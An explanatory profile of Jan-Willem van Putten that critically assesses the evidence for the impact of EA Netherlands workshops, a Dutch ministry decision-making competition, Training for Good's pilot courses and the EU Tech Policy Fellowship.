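# Jan-Willem van Putten: from EA Netherlands to Training for Good and the School for Moral Ambition

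## Who is Jan-Willem van Putten, and what was his part in EA Netherlands?

Jan-Willem van Putten is a Dutch former management consultant who designs programmes that move professionals into work on large and neglected problems. He now works at the School for Moral Ambition, a non-profit foundation in Amsterdam. Its *our team* page lists him as co-founder and executive director.

Van Putten has worked in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with money and careers. Its adherents choose between causes by asking how large each problem is, how few people already work on it and how far extra effort would reduce it. They accept that the answers may favour a different cause from the one they started with. William MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, which van Putten later used in his teaching, sums up the method in five questions: how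 many people benefit, and by how much; whether this is the most effective thing one can do; whether the area is neglected; what would have happened otherwise; and how likely success is, and how good it would be.

A programme's counterfactual impact is the difference between what its participants did and what they would have done without it. Suppose eight of a course's twenty graduates take jobs in public policy. If five of them would have found such jobs anyway, the course changed three careers, and an organiser who claims eight overstates its impact by a factor of almost three. Nobody can directly observe how many would have found such jobs anyway, so evaluators usually estimate the number by following a control group of similar people who did not take the course.

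Most of what van Putten has built belongs to what people in the movement call a talent pipeline, the steps that take someone from first hearing about a problem to a job related to it. These typically start with a talk or workshop, followed by a course, career advice and perhaps a placement of some months at a host organisation. People leave at every step. Those who get furthest are often the ones who would have managed without help, which is why it is so hard to tell what a pipeline has achieved.

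### Consulting and early ventures

Before this work, van Putten spent over three years in management consulting and data analysis at two strategy consultancies, OC&C and EY Parthenon, according to *Jan-Willem van Putten*, a speaker biography from WISE, the education summit in Qatar. When he and two colleagues started the training organisation Training for Good in 2021, they said he had founded several non-profits and social enterprises in education. Neither the WISE biography nor a shorter one from the Austrian conference European Forum Alpbach, also titled *Jan-Willem van Putten*, gives his degrees, the names of those ventures or any dates.

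### Who founded EA Netherlands

Van Putten directed EA Netherlands, the movement's national organisation, but nothing in the documents indicates that he founded it. He did co-found Training for Good, and The School for Moral Ambition's *A movement of ambitious idealists* lists him as one of the school's five founders.

Remmelt Ellen and Sjir Hoeijmakers founded EA Netherlands. In their account of the first year, Ellen and Hoeijmakers (2017) write that they registered the charity in early January 2017, with support from Robert Boogaard and Kellie Liket of Effective Giving, a network of foundations and large donors. They launched it publicly on 28 May with a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer, for which 139 people registered. In a strategy post that year, Ellen listed two staff, himself and Hoeijmakers, who worked full-time under a board of three and were still raising money for their own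 salaries. Hoeijmakers now heads Giving What We Can, which promotes giving pledges, and his biography there, *Sjir Hoeijmakers*, lists him as a co-founder and board member of EA Netherlands.

Neither of the 2017 texts mentions van Putten, although Ellen names other collaborators, even the two people who gave careers workshops. Ellen does not name the three board members, so the texts alone cannot rule out that he was one of them, but his own descriptions of his role make this unlikely. In 2021 he called himself a former "chapter director" in one place and former managing director in another. The WISE biography describes him as co-founder of Training for Good but only as former director of EA Netherlands.

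The nearest thing EA Netherlands had to a relaunch was its change from an all-volunteer group to a staffed non-profit, which happened too late to explain why van Putten would be called a founder. He had left by the summer of 2021, and the organisation hired two full-time community builders in February 2022. Its 2026 vacancy notice, *EA Netherlands is hiring a co director not a joke*, credits the departing co-director, Marieke de Visscher, with a large part in the change.

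Van Putten was no longer managing director of EA Netherlands by 28 July 2021, when he posted *Workshops to Improve Institutional Decision-Making in Government* (2021), an interim report on a project at a Dutch ministry, and signed it as former managing director. By then he was taking part in the incubation programme of Charity Entrepreneurship, a London-based organisation that trains people to found charities. His start date is unknown, but he probably became director no earlier than 2018, because Ellen and Hoeijmakers ran the organisation through 2017 and planned to continue in 2018.

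The group Ellen and Hoeijmakers had built was small and short of money. In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main coordinating body, had turned down their grant request because it found their strategy vague and doubted they could carry it out. The pair had concluded that the Dutch community lacked highly engaged and skilled people, and they wanted colleagues who were "more action-oriented" and had more professional experience than they did. A management consultant fits that description well, but it is unclear how van Putten came to the post.

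### Three people out of twenty-five

The best-known result from his directorship comes from a series of workshops that EA Netherlands ran for people somewhat older than its usual audience, with an average age of about 35. Van Putten reported in 2021 that three of the 25 participants had committed to considerable life changes, pledging large sums of money and switching into high-impact roles. He was replying to someone who doubted that people over thirty would change careers and thought that high-achieving school pupils were a better target. Van Putten called the result a good sign of tractability but said that there had been no control group.

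He said the marketing that drew the 25 participants had targeted Dutch speakers who wanted to do more good. Participants did not need to know anything about effective altruism, and most knew little beyond having heard of it.

Three in 25 is 12 per cent, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 per cent (a 95 per cent interval, using Wilson's method). An organiser who repeated the workshops with similar participants could reasonably expect anywhere from one to seven converts in a group of 25, a range wide enough to make budgeting difficult.

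The interval accounts only for chance, not for self-selection, which probably matters more here. People who sign up for a programme about doing more good are already looking for a change, and some would have found one within a year or two without a workshop. If one of the three was such a person, the workshops changed two lives out of 25, and if all three were, they changed none; van Putten's figures are consistent with both.

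A control group of ordinary size would not have made the result conclusive. Even if EA Netherlands had put another 25 applicants on a waiting list and none of them had made a comparable change, the difference could have been due to chance. If the workshops had no effect and three of the fifty people were going to change course anyway, all three would land in the same group nearly a quarter of the time. To distinguish a true rate of 12 per cent from a background rate of 4 per cent with any confidence, the organisers would have needed hundreds of participants, more than any national group of that size could recruit.

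The evidence has smaller gaps too. Van Putten did not report how many of their commitments the three kept. They may also have been among the youngest participants, since an average age of 35 allows for some in their twenties. If so, we can learn little from them about mid-career professionals. He also had no comparable figure for school pupils or students, though the original objection was about which group to approach first.

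The three who did respond are still weak evidence against the view that professionals in their thirties almost never respond to this kind of outreach, particularly as most of the group had arrived knowing next to nothing about the movement. The response rate may also be the wrong measure. Ellen and Hoeijmakers had argued in 2017 that people's capacity to do good is very unequal, so that a few individuals account for most of the total. On that view, one senior person who moves into the right job, or gives away a large part of a high income, could justify many workshops that had no effect on anyone. That is a reason to try the workshops again and measure them better. Showing that they had already worked would require the sums pledged, the jobs taken and the cost of the workshops, and van Putten gave none of these.

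### The Impact Challenge at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs

His other documented project from these years applied the same approach to government, starting with a plan for workshops for policymakers. The *July 2020* (2020) grant report from EA Funds, a group of donor-financed funds within the movement, lists $13,000 to EA Netherlands for the workshops, paid that August. A second grant, of $17,411, went to a team of five who called themselves the Impactmakers in April 2021, and the ministry covered the rest of the budget. The team was van Putten, Emil Iftekhar, Reijer Knol, Jason Wang and Lisa Gotoh, a policy officer at the ministry who pitched the idea there.

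The organisers interviewed seven civil servants, drafted material, tested it and cut much of it after hearing that it was too complex. The resulting ten-month competition started in January 2021, with thirty-eight civil servants in six teams. Two workshops introduced MacAskill's five questions, common biases, decisions under uncertainty and multi-criteria analysis, a method in which officials list what they care about, weight each item and score the options against it. Each team then developed a proposal for improving the ministry, with the organisers as facilitators, and a jury picked a winner.

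The organisers mentioned effective altruism only briefly and presented the sessions as professional development, because they did not want to suggest a political or philosophical affiliation or to look like lobbyists. This is in some tension with how they described the project to their own movement, where they counted making civil servants "more value aligned" among its effects. They were hardly secretive, though, since every participant received a copy of *Doing Good Better*.

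More than half of the participants and teams dropped out, many of them after the summer, and younger participants were especially likely to leave. Three proposals reached the final: a platform for finding expertise within the ministry, specialist career tracks, and regular red teaming, in which a group is assigned to attack a draft policy before the ministry adopts it. Red teaming won. The Challenge's most concrete result was that the ministry's Strategic Advisory Unit began testing red teaming on two internal strategies.

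Participants gave the programme lukewarm ratings in the final survey, with an overall score of 3.8 out of 5. Among the specific benefits, a useful new network scored highest at 3.6. Better decisions during the policy process, the programme's main aim, scored 3.0, and skills for starting one's own projects scored lowest at 2.8. Only 53 per cent responded, and those who had stayed to the end were presumably more likely to do so, which would inflate the averages. The organisers wrote that they remained uncertain how much impact the project had.

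They also saw wider signs of interest. An ambassador introduced the five questions to the staff of a mission abroad, and the Strategic Advisory Unit invited the philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of the movement, to give a keynote. It is hard to credit the Challenge with much of this, because Gotoh had been spreading these ideas at the ministry since 2017, had brought in Peter Singer for a lecture and had handed out almost a hundred books.

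In EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) grant report, Max Daniel, the fund manager who recommended the second grant, called it "a reasonably cheap way to introduce EA-related ideas to a valuable audience". The two grants came to about $800 for each person who started and at least $1,600 for each who stayed, not counting the ministry's share or the volunteers' time. Daniel added that before giving the team more money, he would want to assess the project's impact and look more closely at how well they understood the research.

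While discussing a different grant in the same report, he raised a doubt that applies equally here. Tools that improve decisions in general mostly help an institution reach its existing goals, and he believed that for many institutions nobody knew whether this would be good for the world on balance. Van Putten and his colleagues started from the opposite intuition, that a ministry's reach makes even slightly better decisions worth a great deal. Two trials of red teaming cannot settle that disagreement. To make progress on it, someone would have to find a policy that changed because of the exercise and judge whether the change was for the better.

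By the time the organisers published their final report, van Putten was signing as director of Training for Good. He had already used Gotoh's knowledge of the ministry for a programme on policy careers there.

EA Netherlands grew quickly after van Putten left. Completions of its introductory course rose from 45 in 2021 to about 400 in 2022, and the number of university groups rose from one to thirteen. The organisation dated these gains from February 2022, when it hired two full-time staff. It also had outside help from the best-selling historian Rutger Bregman, who had begun to write about effective altruism in the Dutch press and would later found the School for Moral Ambition with van Putten.

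## How was Training for Good founded, and what did its first year test?

Van Putten met Cillian Crosson and Steve Thompson in 2021 at Charity Entrepreneurship's two-month incubation programme. Charity Entrepreneurship, now called Ambitious Impact, reported more than 2,000 applications that year and 27 graduates from 16 countries. The programme produced five new charities, which received $537,000 in grants between them. Van Putten, Crosson and Thompson founded one of the five, Training for Good. It received $175,000, while none of the others received more than $100,000.

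The idea for Training for Good predated its team. In January 2021 Savoie and Agarwalla, in *Why EA meta, and the top 3 charity ideas in the space*, recommended an "EA training" organisation to that year's applicants, after Charity Entrepreneurship spoke to more than 40 experts about flaws in the movement. They argued that the most important skill shortages change faster than people can retrain. Their proposed organisation would survey the movement once or twice a year and run two to four short courses, each on a different skill, with about half the material from existing sources.

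Some people doubted this from the start. An adviser at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity in *Training bottlenecks in EA professional skills*, thought effective altruists were unlikely to quickly teach general skills, such as writing, better than existing teachers did. The adviser preferred mentors who give frequent feedback on real work. A commenter on Savoie and Agarwalla's post doubted that a three-week course would improve anyone's skills much, and suspected that employers really wanted people who had credibly demonstrated a skill. Charity Entrepreneurship replied that a dedicated organisation would have more time than an individual to find and combine the best existing material, and agreed that proof of ability mattered.

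### The founders and the problems they named

Van Putten had experience from consulting, EA Netherlands and the Impact Challenge at the foreign ministry. Crosson had studied mathematics and English literature at Trinity College Dublin, taught in a primary school for two years and spent a year as training officer of NiteLine Dublin, a student mental health organisation. Thompson knew the most about training adults but joined only half-time. He had co-founded the Entrepreneurs Academy in Ireland and worked for over ten years as a leadership development consultant to companies.

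In its launch announcement of October 2021, Training for Good named two problems. The first was under-used talent. Surveys counted over 6,000 committed effective altruists, most of whom wanted a high-impact career, and many could not find a way into one. The founders worried that such people drift away, and that recruiting more achieves little while the existing ones have nothing to do. The second problem was a shortage of particular skills. Funding had grown faster than the number of people able to spend it well. The founders cited an estimate by Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours that donors had committed about $46 billion to some of the movement's causes. Todd thought the movement needed researchers who could come up with very large projects, managers who could run them and grantmakers who could judge them.

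The two problems call for different courses, because fixing a shortage of grantmakers takes a few people with rare abilities, while thousands of under-used people need many openings. One commenter on the announcement warned the founders against confusing high-impact jobs with jobs at effective altruist organisations, which could not absorb many more people in the medium term.

Their method was a three-step cycle. First, they would identify a skill shortage through interviews, surveys and small experiments. Next, they would design a programme, adapting existing material where they could. Finally, they would deliver it, mostly online, using techniques from educational psychology such as spaced repetition, in which learners return to the same material at intervals. They acknowledged that training might be the wrong answer to either problem and called the first year an "exploration year", in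 which they would prioritise learning what worked over direct impact.

### How they chose four pilots out of forty ideas

The founders started with a list of more than 40 possible programmes, drawn from Charity Entrepreneurship's suggestions, forum posts and their own brainstorming. They ranked these with a weighted factor model, scoring each idea on several criteria and adding up the weighted scores. They then roughly calculated the expected impact of the top ten and picked four of them.

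The published weights add up to 105 per cent. Rounding seven weights to whole numbers can shift the total by at most 3.5 points, so either one of the weights is a misprint or the founders never scaled them to add up to 100. If they never scaled them, the ranking is unaffected, because every idea's total is too high by the same factor.

The table below divides each weight by 1.05 and applies it to an invented programme, a two-day public speaking course for charity staff. The scores, from 0 to 10, are also invented.

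| Criterion | Published weight | Rescaled weight | Invented score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainability: can people learn this from a course? | 27% | 25.7% | 8 | 2.06 |
| Ease of measuring results | 17% | 16.2% | 4 | 0.65 |
| Fit with the founding team | 15% | 14.3% | 9 | 1.29 |
| Speed of feedback | 14% | 13.3% | 7 | 0.93 |
| Strength of the theory of change | 12% | 11.4% | 3 | 0.34 |
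| Ease of recruiting participants | 12% | 11.4% | 8 | 0.91 |
| Neglectedness | 8% | 7.6% | 2 | 0.15 |
| **Total** | **105%** | **100%** | | **6.33** |

The public speaking course scores a respectable 6.33, even though it hardly matters to any important problem and plenty of other people teach the subject. Its theory of change, the account of how its activities would lead to the good it aims for, scores 3. Raising that to 10 would add only 0.8 points to the total, about as much as three extra points for trainability. The size of the problem is not one of the criteria. It could affect the choice only through the impact estimates, which the founders made for ten of more than forty ideas, so a programme on a very large problem with slow and unclear results could be dropped before anyone had estimated its value. This is defensible for a year of exploration, since the founders would learn little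 from a pilot whose results they couldn't interpret.

The four winners were a salary negotiation course for people who earn in order to give, a course on civil service careers, a week-long retreat for executives with at least ten years' experience, and a course for aspiring grantmakers. None was about AI. The founders thought there was about a 65 per cent chance that they would drop at least one.

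The founders did drop one pilot, the retreat. It appears neither in Training for Good's later list of programmes nor in *Training for Good*, the charity's profile on the website of its incubator, Charity Entrepreneurship. The retreat was the pilot closest to van Putten's earlier experience, and he had defended it with his three-out-of-25 result from EA Netherlands. The founders had wanted to test the retreat's audience because the movement had neglected it. A year later they were concentrating on people in the first five years of a career, including older professionals who were switching fields.

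### What they ran, and why six programmes ended

Training for Good ran about seven programmes in its first year, with two founders working full-time and one half-time. In November 2022 it announced that it had discontinued six of them. It kept the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, which prepared people for jobs in European technology policy and had not been among the four planned pilots.

Salary negotiation training should have been the easiest to evaluate, because its result is a sum of money. Training for Good's *Apply to Negotiating for Good* describes a three-hour workshop and a later 90-minute practice session. The training was free, but the organisers asked participants to pledge at least half of any raise to effective charities. About 25 people attended the first round in late 2021, and 35 took part in February 2022. The February group rated the course 9.1 out of 10, and their average confidence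 in their negotiating skills rose from 2.3 to 3 out of 5.

At launch, the founders had predicted that this programme would direct an extra $20,000 to $22,000 to effective organisations. Participants pledged half of each raise, so $20,000 in donations would have required $40,000 in raises, or about $1,150 for each of the 35 participants. The founders could have checked this with a short follow-up survey, but the November update gives no figure for raises or donations. It gives a more basic reason for stopping, which is that the team was unsure whether the course did any good on balance. A raise might keep someone in a job and donating modestly when they could do more good working directly on a problem, or it might discourage someone suited to trading or entrepreneurship from moving to a much better paid career. Measuring the raises more carefully would not have resolved that doubt, because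 a larger raise also gives people a stronger reason to stay in their current jobs.

The grantmaking course was the only one the team judged largely unsuccessful. Training for Good's plan, *Impact Grantmaking*, was for up to about 20 people to study for at least ten hours a week over eight weeks, after which each would recommend how to spend $50,000 of real money. The planners hoped that roughly five to nine of them would have grantmaking jobs within six months. About ten people took a shorter, lighter version without the money. The team suspected that this was the main reason for the failure, since most participants never saw a real use for what they were learning. If so, the pilot is weak evidence about whether the programme would have worked as designed.

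There were other reasons to doubt the programme. Crosson had talked to about 20 grantmakers, who broadly agreed that an excellent grantmaker must first be a strong generalist with deep knowledge of a particular field, which no eight-week course can supply. The plan also listed ways the programme could do harm. One was that a graduate might look better than an untrained rival and get the job, even though the rival would have been the better grantmaker with the same practice. The team also thought that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had met much of the need with a scheme that gave individuals money to regrant. That reason no longer held when the November update came out, because FTX had filed for bankruptcy four days earlier.

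The planned civil service course became Impactful Policy Careers, which began as a two-day programme in December 2021. *4 lessons from EAs working in European policy* (van Putten and Crosson, 2022) described a pilot that combined a career planning workshop and a question session with people already in the field. A four-week version followed in March 2022. The team observed several moves into policy jobs that it considered higher-impact, and participants attributed a substantial part of these moves to the workshop. On this evidence it was the most successful of the six. When Training for Good gave it up, van Putten brought together three people to take it over: Thijs Jacobs and Jana Wilke, who had taken the course, and Moritz von Knebel, a former research intern at Training for Good.

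Their late 2022 round is also the best documented, in *What We've Learned from running an Impactful Policy Careers Workshop Series* (von Knebel, Jacobs and Wilke, 2023). The organisers received 85 applications and admitted about 70 people, 27 of whom answered the final survey. Fourteen reported short-term changes to their career plans, which is just over half of the respondents but only a fifth of the participants if none of the non-respondents changed their plans. The organisers acknowledged both this non-response bias and their own interest in a good result. They concluded that the programme had a substantial counterfactual effect, but a survey without a comparison group cannot support that conclusion.

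The Red Team Challenge applied the exercise that had won the ministry's competition to the movement's own beliefs. According to *Apply for Red Team Challenge*, teams of two to four would attend a workshop and then spend about 16 hours per person over four weeks criticising a claim of their choice. Thirty-five people in ten teams took part in 2022, and some published their critiques. Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry, for example, examined a paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney on whether anyone can predict the far future well enough to improve it. Training for Good's *Red Teaming Topics* listed claims that teams could criticise, including that aspiring effective altruists should pursue AI policy careers in the EU, a premise of the fellowship that Training for Good had announced a few weeks earlier. Crosson had expected to repeat the challenge one to four times a year if it went well.

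Two smaller programmes served people who had already shown promise. Capacity Ventures gave about ten aspiring entrepreneurs a three-day online bootcamp, after which they were to carry out their own projects over one to six months. All of them had reached the final stages of Charity Entrepreneurship's selection, so they were likely to do well with or without the course. The coaching programme subsidised professional coaching for 20 leaders and other promising people. *Apply for Professional Coaching* (Crosson and Thompson, 2022) offered four one-hour sessions with one of three coaches, including Thompson, at a price the client chose, up to $175. When a reader asked how this differed from applying to the coaches directly, another answered that the subsidy helped people who could not pay, and that a central service could match clients with coaches and compare results.

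The team gave specific evidence against only two of the six, salary negotiation and grantmaking. It stopped the others mainly to concentrate on something it thought was better.

### Measured against the launch promise

At launch, the founders gave themselves until September 2022 to show early signs of impact. They expected to compare participants with similar control groups and find that more participants were entering high-impact careers or reaching final interviews, that participants had clearly better career plans, or that those already in valuable roles were having more impact. If they found none of this, they would consider moving away from training or closing down.

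The November update reports no comparison with a control group for any programme, so the test they had defined did not take place. Most programmes had 10 to 35 people, so the groups were as small as those at EA Netherlands and unlikely to give a clear answer, but the team could still have tried. The policy workshop ran in December and again in March, so they could have randomly assigned applicants to the two dates and compared the groups just before the second workshop began. The founders also knew of a precedent, because their launch announcement cited studies by Animal Advocacy Careers, another Charity Entrepreneurship charity, that compared the cost-effectiveness of its course and its advising calls.

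Most of the numbers they published are attendance figures and ratings. Before the charity existed, Savoie and Agarwalla had warned that asking people whether they liked an advising session does not show whether they acted differently afterwards. The job changes after the policy workshop are better evidence, but the update does not include a count of them.

The founders kept Training for Good open but decided to run only fellowships that combined training with stipends, mentors and placements, and that led directly to entry-level jobs in careers that are hard to enter, mainly policy and journalism. Their main reason was the EU fellowship, which had placed seven people at European think tanks and which the team rated far above everything else it had tried. The team also thought that it had spread itself too thinly and that it was good at building partnerships. It argued that a placement leaves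 fewer steps between the programme and a career than a course does, and shows within about six months whether employers want the person. The change brought the organisation close to the view of its early critics, who had thought that people needed feedback on real work and a way to prove themselves more than they needed courses.

Narrowing the focus was probably right even on thin evidence, since nobody can run seven programmes well with two and a half people. But the placements were a weak basis for ranking the fellowship so far ahead. Training for Good had arranged them itself, and they had not yet finished, so nobody could know how many would lead to permanent jobs. The team also said it did not expect to write up detailed lessons from the discontinued programmes soon, although it offered to share materials with anyone who wanted to continue one. That was a real loss to other organisers,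 because the year was mainly supposed to produce information.

By Charity Entrepreneurship's count, Training for Good had still raised $1.54 million by January 2023, almost nine times its seed grant. The team planned to estimate each fellow's counterfactual impact over a lifetime and count only the part attributable to the programme. Because these estimates would be the team's own guesses, it also planned an external review for the second half of 2023, partly to correct for its motivated reasoning.

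## How did the EU Tech Policy Fellowship work, and what came of it?

In January 2022, two months before van Putten announced the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, he and Crosson published four lessons about policy careers. The lessons came from a two-hour discussion with about ten people in European policy, all from the effective altruism movement. Van Putten and Crosson asked readers not to change their minds much on such thin evidence.

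One lesson was that a civil servant could quickly become the government's expert on a subject that few colleagues cared about, and AI was the leading example. Another was that party politics was worth considering, although most people avoid it because they will probably fail. The first effective altruist in a party could do more to set its agenda than later ones. Someone torn between two parties should consider the more conservative one, where fewer members push for change. Van Putten and Crosson added that future candidates should be careful about associating themselves with effective altruism until they knew how it would affect their chances of election.

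They also advised readers to explore the field before choosing a path, which became one of the purposes of the fellowship. Their remaining lesson was that advocacy groups struggled to find people who could write proposals that a parliament might pass, because this takes knowledge of the law, a sense of what is politically possible and skill in persuading officials. People usually learn these things through a law degree or in a parliament or the civil service, so van Putten and Crosson thought that graduates should sometimes work there before joining an advocacy group. The fellowship, however, sent many of its own graduates straight to think tanks. A placement can teach some of the same skills, but three or four months is a short time to learn them.

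### From application to placement

Van Putten announced the fellowship on 30 March 2022. Training for Good wanted EU citizens who were finishing their studies or had recently graduated, and considered a technical background a plus. Applicants filled in a form, spent one to two hours on a test task and had an interview of up to an hour with Training for Good and their potential host organisation.

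The fellows began with a part-time online study group, planned for six weeks from mid-July. Each week they had about four hours of reading and an hour's discussion on technology policy and AI governance, the rules and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. They then spent a week in Brussels at workshops, talks and networking events, with travel, food and accommodation paid.

After Brussels, the fellows split into two groups. Some went to a host organisation for three to four months, where they had set tasks and attended team meetings. The first hosts included two think tanks, The Future Society and the Centre for European Policy Studies, and the NLAI Coalition, a Dutch partnership of government, companies and universities. Others spent a month applying for jobs at the European Commission, in party politics or elsewhere, with support from mentors, interview training and feedback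 on their applications. Both groups could receive a stipend, usually €1,250 to €1,750 a month.

Training for Good reasoned that the first job in European policy is hard to get, but that people who have one can build up influence over time. It thought many good candidates never applied because they lacked contacts, confidence or practice with applications. Helping them at the start could therefore change a whole career, and a stipend would let people try a path they could not otherwise afford. This reasoning is plausible, but helping people early also makes the programme hard to evaluate, because the earlier in a career the help comes, the less anyone knows about what the person would have done without it.

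The organisers changed the format with each edition. The table shows what they announced.

| Edition | Online study | Time in Brussels | Placement | Monthly stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 weeks | 1 week | 3–4 months | €1,250–€1,750 |
| 2023 | 7 weeks | 2 weeks | about 5 months | €1,750–€2,250 |
| Winter 2024 | 8 weeks | 10 days | 4–6 months | up to €2,250 |
| Summer 2024 | 8 weeks | 7 days | 4–6 months | €2,000 |

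For 2023, Training for Good added a second Brussels week, in which fellows would draw up a policy proposal based on their reading. It also added a personality test to the selection process and began asking for grit and an ability to work under pressure. From 2024 the programme ran twice a year. According to *Applications for EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2024 now open*, fellows could choose either training with some career coaching or training followed by a placement. The programme no longer included a paid month of job applications. The summer 2024 round, announced in *Applications for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship*, added a specialisation in international governance and allowed rare exceptions to the citizenship rule.

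By 2025 the reading extended well beyond EU policy. In *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, Israel Mason-Williams describes weekly debates on global regulation, the geopolitics of AI and compute governance (regulating AI through the chips and data centres it needs). The release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 during the course prompted a discussion of how companies finance AI.

### Six placements or seven

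Twelve people took part in 2022. In its November update that year, Training for Good reported that six were in four-month placements at think tanks, four had received help with applications and two were using what they had learned for other goals, one of them during a doctorate at Stanford. The update's summary lists seven successful placements, but six is the safer figure because the breakdown covers all twelve participants and mentions no placement among the other six.

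The fellows gave an average of 4.9 out of 5 when asked how likely they were to recommend the programme. They answered after the online sessions and the Brussels week but before completing their placements, so the score shows that they liked the training, not whether it got anyone a job.

Better evidence came in late 2024, when Talos Network, which took over the fellowship, wrote in a fundraising appeal that most fellows from 2022 and 2023 had moved into AI policy. Some worked full-time at the EU AI Office, which enforces part of the AI Act, at the UK's AI Safety Institute or at think tanks. One unnamed fellow was co-chairing a working group on the code of practice that accompanies the Act. These are the cohorts closest to van Putten's time at Training for Good, and the list is impressive for a group of about 30 people at the start of their careers.

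A year later Talos Network reported that 58 of 83 alumni, or 70 per cent, were in roles that contribute directly to AI policy and safety. It did not explain why it counted 83 people when it said its alumni network had more than 100. The others may have finished too recently. If none of them had found such a role, the share would be below 58 per cent, which would still be high and above the rate implied by Talos's own goal. In the funding application *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, Conrad had set a goal for 2030 of more than 400 graduates and more than 200 moves into AI policy careers, or about half.

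None of these figures measures the programme's counterfactual impact, which has become harder to estimate as the programme has grown more popular. It took 12 of 32 applicants in 2022, and for spring 2025 it had nearly 1,000 applicants for perhaps 20 places. A programme that admits one applicant in fifty will pick people who are likely to do well anywhere, so it is harder to tell how much the fellowship contributed to their later success.

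Kathrin Gardhouse's career illustrates the problem. According to *Kathrin Gardhouse*, a profile from the legal research institute LawAI, Talos placed her at The Future Society, where she advised on how to implement the AI Act. The Future Society later hired her as a senior associate, according to Tech Policy Press' *Kathrin Gardhouse*. A placement is supposed to lead to a job like this, but she had already worked as a data protection officer and AI governance consultant, and was policy lead of a Canadian AI safety group that advised governments. She might well have found a similar job without Talos, though perhaps later or in Canada.

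Other fellows had also started down this path before Talos accepted them. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, took three Talos fellows in October 2025, and one of them, Thomas van Damme, had already completed a different research fellowship (*Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*). If several programmes count the same person's next job as a success, their combined results will exceed the number of careers that changed.

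A reader of the 2025 appeal also asked whether Talos fellows do more to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe than whoever would otherwise have got the job. The fellowship may change a fellow's life completely and still leave the think tank with an employee about as good as the one it would have hired anyway. Talos's best answer is a 2025 survey by 80,000 Hours of hiring needs at AI safety organisations, which by Talos's account ranked it second in the world as a source of policy talent. Employers evidently value its fellows, which suggests that they are better than the next candidate, but the ranking doesn't show how much better.

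Talos could learn more about the fellowship's effect by tracking applicants who narrowly miss a place. With so many applicants, they must be nearly as strong as those who narrowly get one. If Talos followed 20 of them from each of three cohorts and found that 40 per cent had entered AI policy, compared with 70 per cent of fellows, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

Training for Good had promised an outside check of this kind for the second half of 2023. That December, in *Hiring a CEO and EU Tech Policy Lead*, it wrote that an external evaluation was under way and that it expected to publish the results in early 2024. It also wrote that early indicators were so good that it had decided to double the programme. It does not seem to have published the evaluation. Talos mentioned none in its 2024 and 2025 appeals, and in 2025 it cited the 80,000 Hours survey as its independent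 validation. The organisers doubled the programme before outsiders could read any evidence that it worked. The evidence they have published since comes mostly from Talos itself.

### Who paid for it

The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, supported the first cohort. Longterm Wiki's database entry *8-month programme helping ambitious graduates to launch EU policy careers* lists a grant of about $69,000 in July 2022 for a fellowship with some ten trainees. The database also records about $114,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which Training for Good thanked for supporting the 2023 edition.

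Larger sums came from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It recommended two grants totalling $461,069 for two cohorts and Training for Good's running costs, and later $662,378 to Talos, according to Open Philanthropy's *Talos Network General Support*. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a $129,000 grant for the fellowship (*Talos Network*, 2026). The institute also hosts fellows and has hired at least one.

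Talos came close to running out of money in late 2024, when it had funds only until January 2025 and was looking for most of a $2.9 million annual budget. Conrad's application on a crowdfunding site for charitable projects raised nothing. A year later, Talos still depended mainly on Coefficient Giving, and it reported that some government bodies and think tanks hesitate to take staff whose pay comes entirely from one American donor. It asked for €200,000 from other sources to pay for placements in European governments. The hesitation is reasonable, because these fellows help write and enforce rules for an industry on which the donor has strong views.

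The $2.9 million was meant to support 35 to 40 new fellows, which comes to more than $70,000 each, although it also covered a search for a chief executive and the start of a new programme. If 70 per cent of fellows enter the field and half of those would have done so anyway, Talos would be spending about $200,000 for each career it changes. A donor who thinks good European rules could prevent a catastrophe may find that cheap, but would want to know whether half is a good estimate of how many would have entered the field anyway.

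### Did the fellows help to write the AI Act?

Rutger Bregman, van Putten's later co-founder, gave a more dramatic account of the fellowship in *After 10 Years of Writing, It’s Time to Take Action* (2024). He wrote that van Putten saw several years before ChatGPT that AI could be a very big deal and that the Dutch government lacked the knowledge to regulate it. Van Putten then began luring experts away from Big Tech and training them for Brussels, according to Bregman, who said these fellows made "significant contributions" to the AI Act, which had just passed.

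The documents show that Van Putten was early by months rather than years. He announced the fellowship exactly eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and he and Crosson had called AI a neglected subject in government two months before the announcement. He had not made that point in anything he published earlier, and none of the four pilots that Training for Good planned in October 2021 was about AI. He may well have believed it for longer, since effective altruists had worried about advanced AI for years. If so, he deserves credit for acting on an idea that was common in his movement but rare outside it. The Dutch government hardly features in the programme, apart from its part in the NLAI Coalition.

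The claim about Big Tech does not match how the fellowship recruited. It advertised to students and recent graduates. For 2023 it required a bachelor's degree and sought applicants with a passion for technology, which they could show through their studies or a deep interest. Some fellows had advanced technical training, and a few may have left jobs at large technology companies, but Training for Good's and Talos's accounts of their alumni don't mention anyone who did. The stipend was at most €2,250 a month, which would not have attracted many senior engineers.

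It is harder to tell whether fellows contributed to the Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 17 months before the first placements began. Two cohorts had started placements by the time negotiators from the Parliament and the member states agreed on its main content in December 2023. The six fellows of 2022 were at their think tanks while the member states were settling their common position, and the next group arrived in September 2023, for the last three months of the talks. Fellows in both cohorts could have drafted briefings or suggested amendments, and Training for Good listed influencing the "tail" of the legislative process among its aims for the 2023 edition.

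The fellowship focused mainly on what would come after the EU AI Act. In autumn 2023 the post *Opportunities for impact beyond the EU AI Act* encouraged people to apply because the law would need enforcing and European standards bodies still had to turn its general requirements into technical detail. It compared the task with enforcing the EU's data protection law, a job national authorities share, and predicted that the new enforcers would be short of staff. It also proposed lobbying for AI safety funding in the EU budget that starts in 2028.

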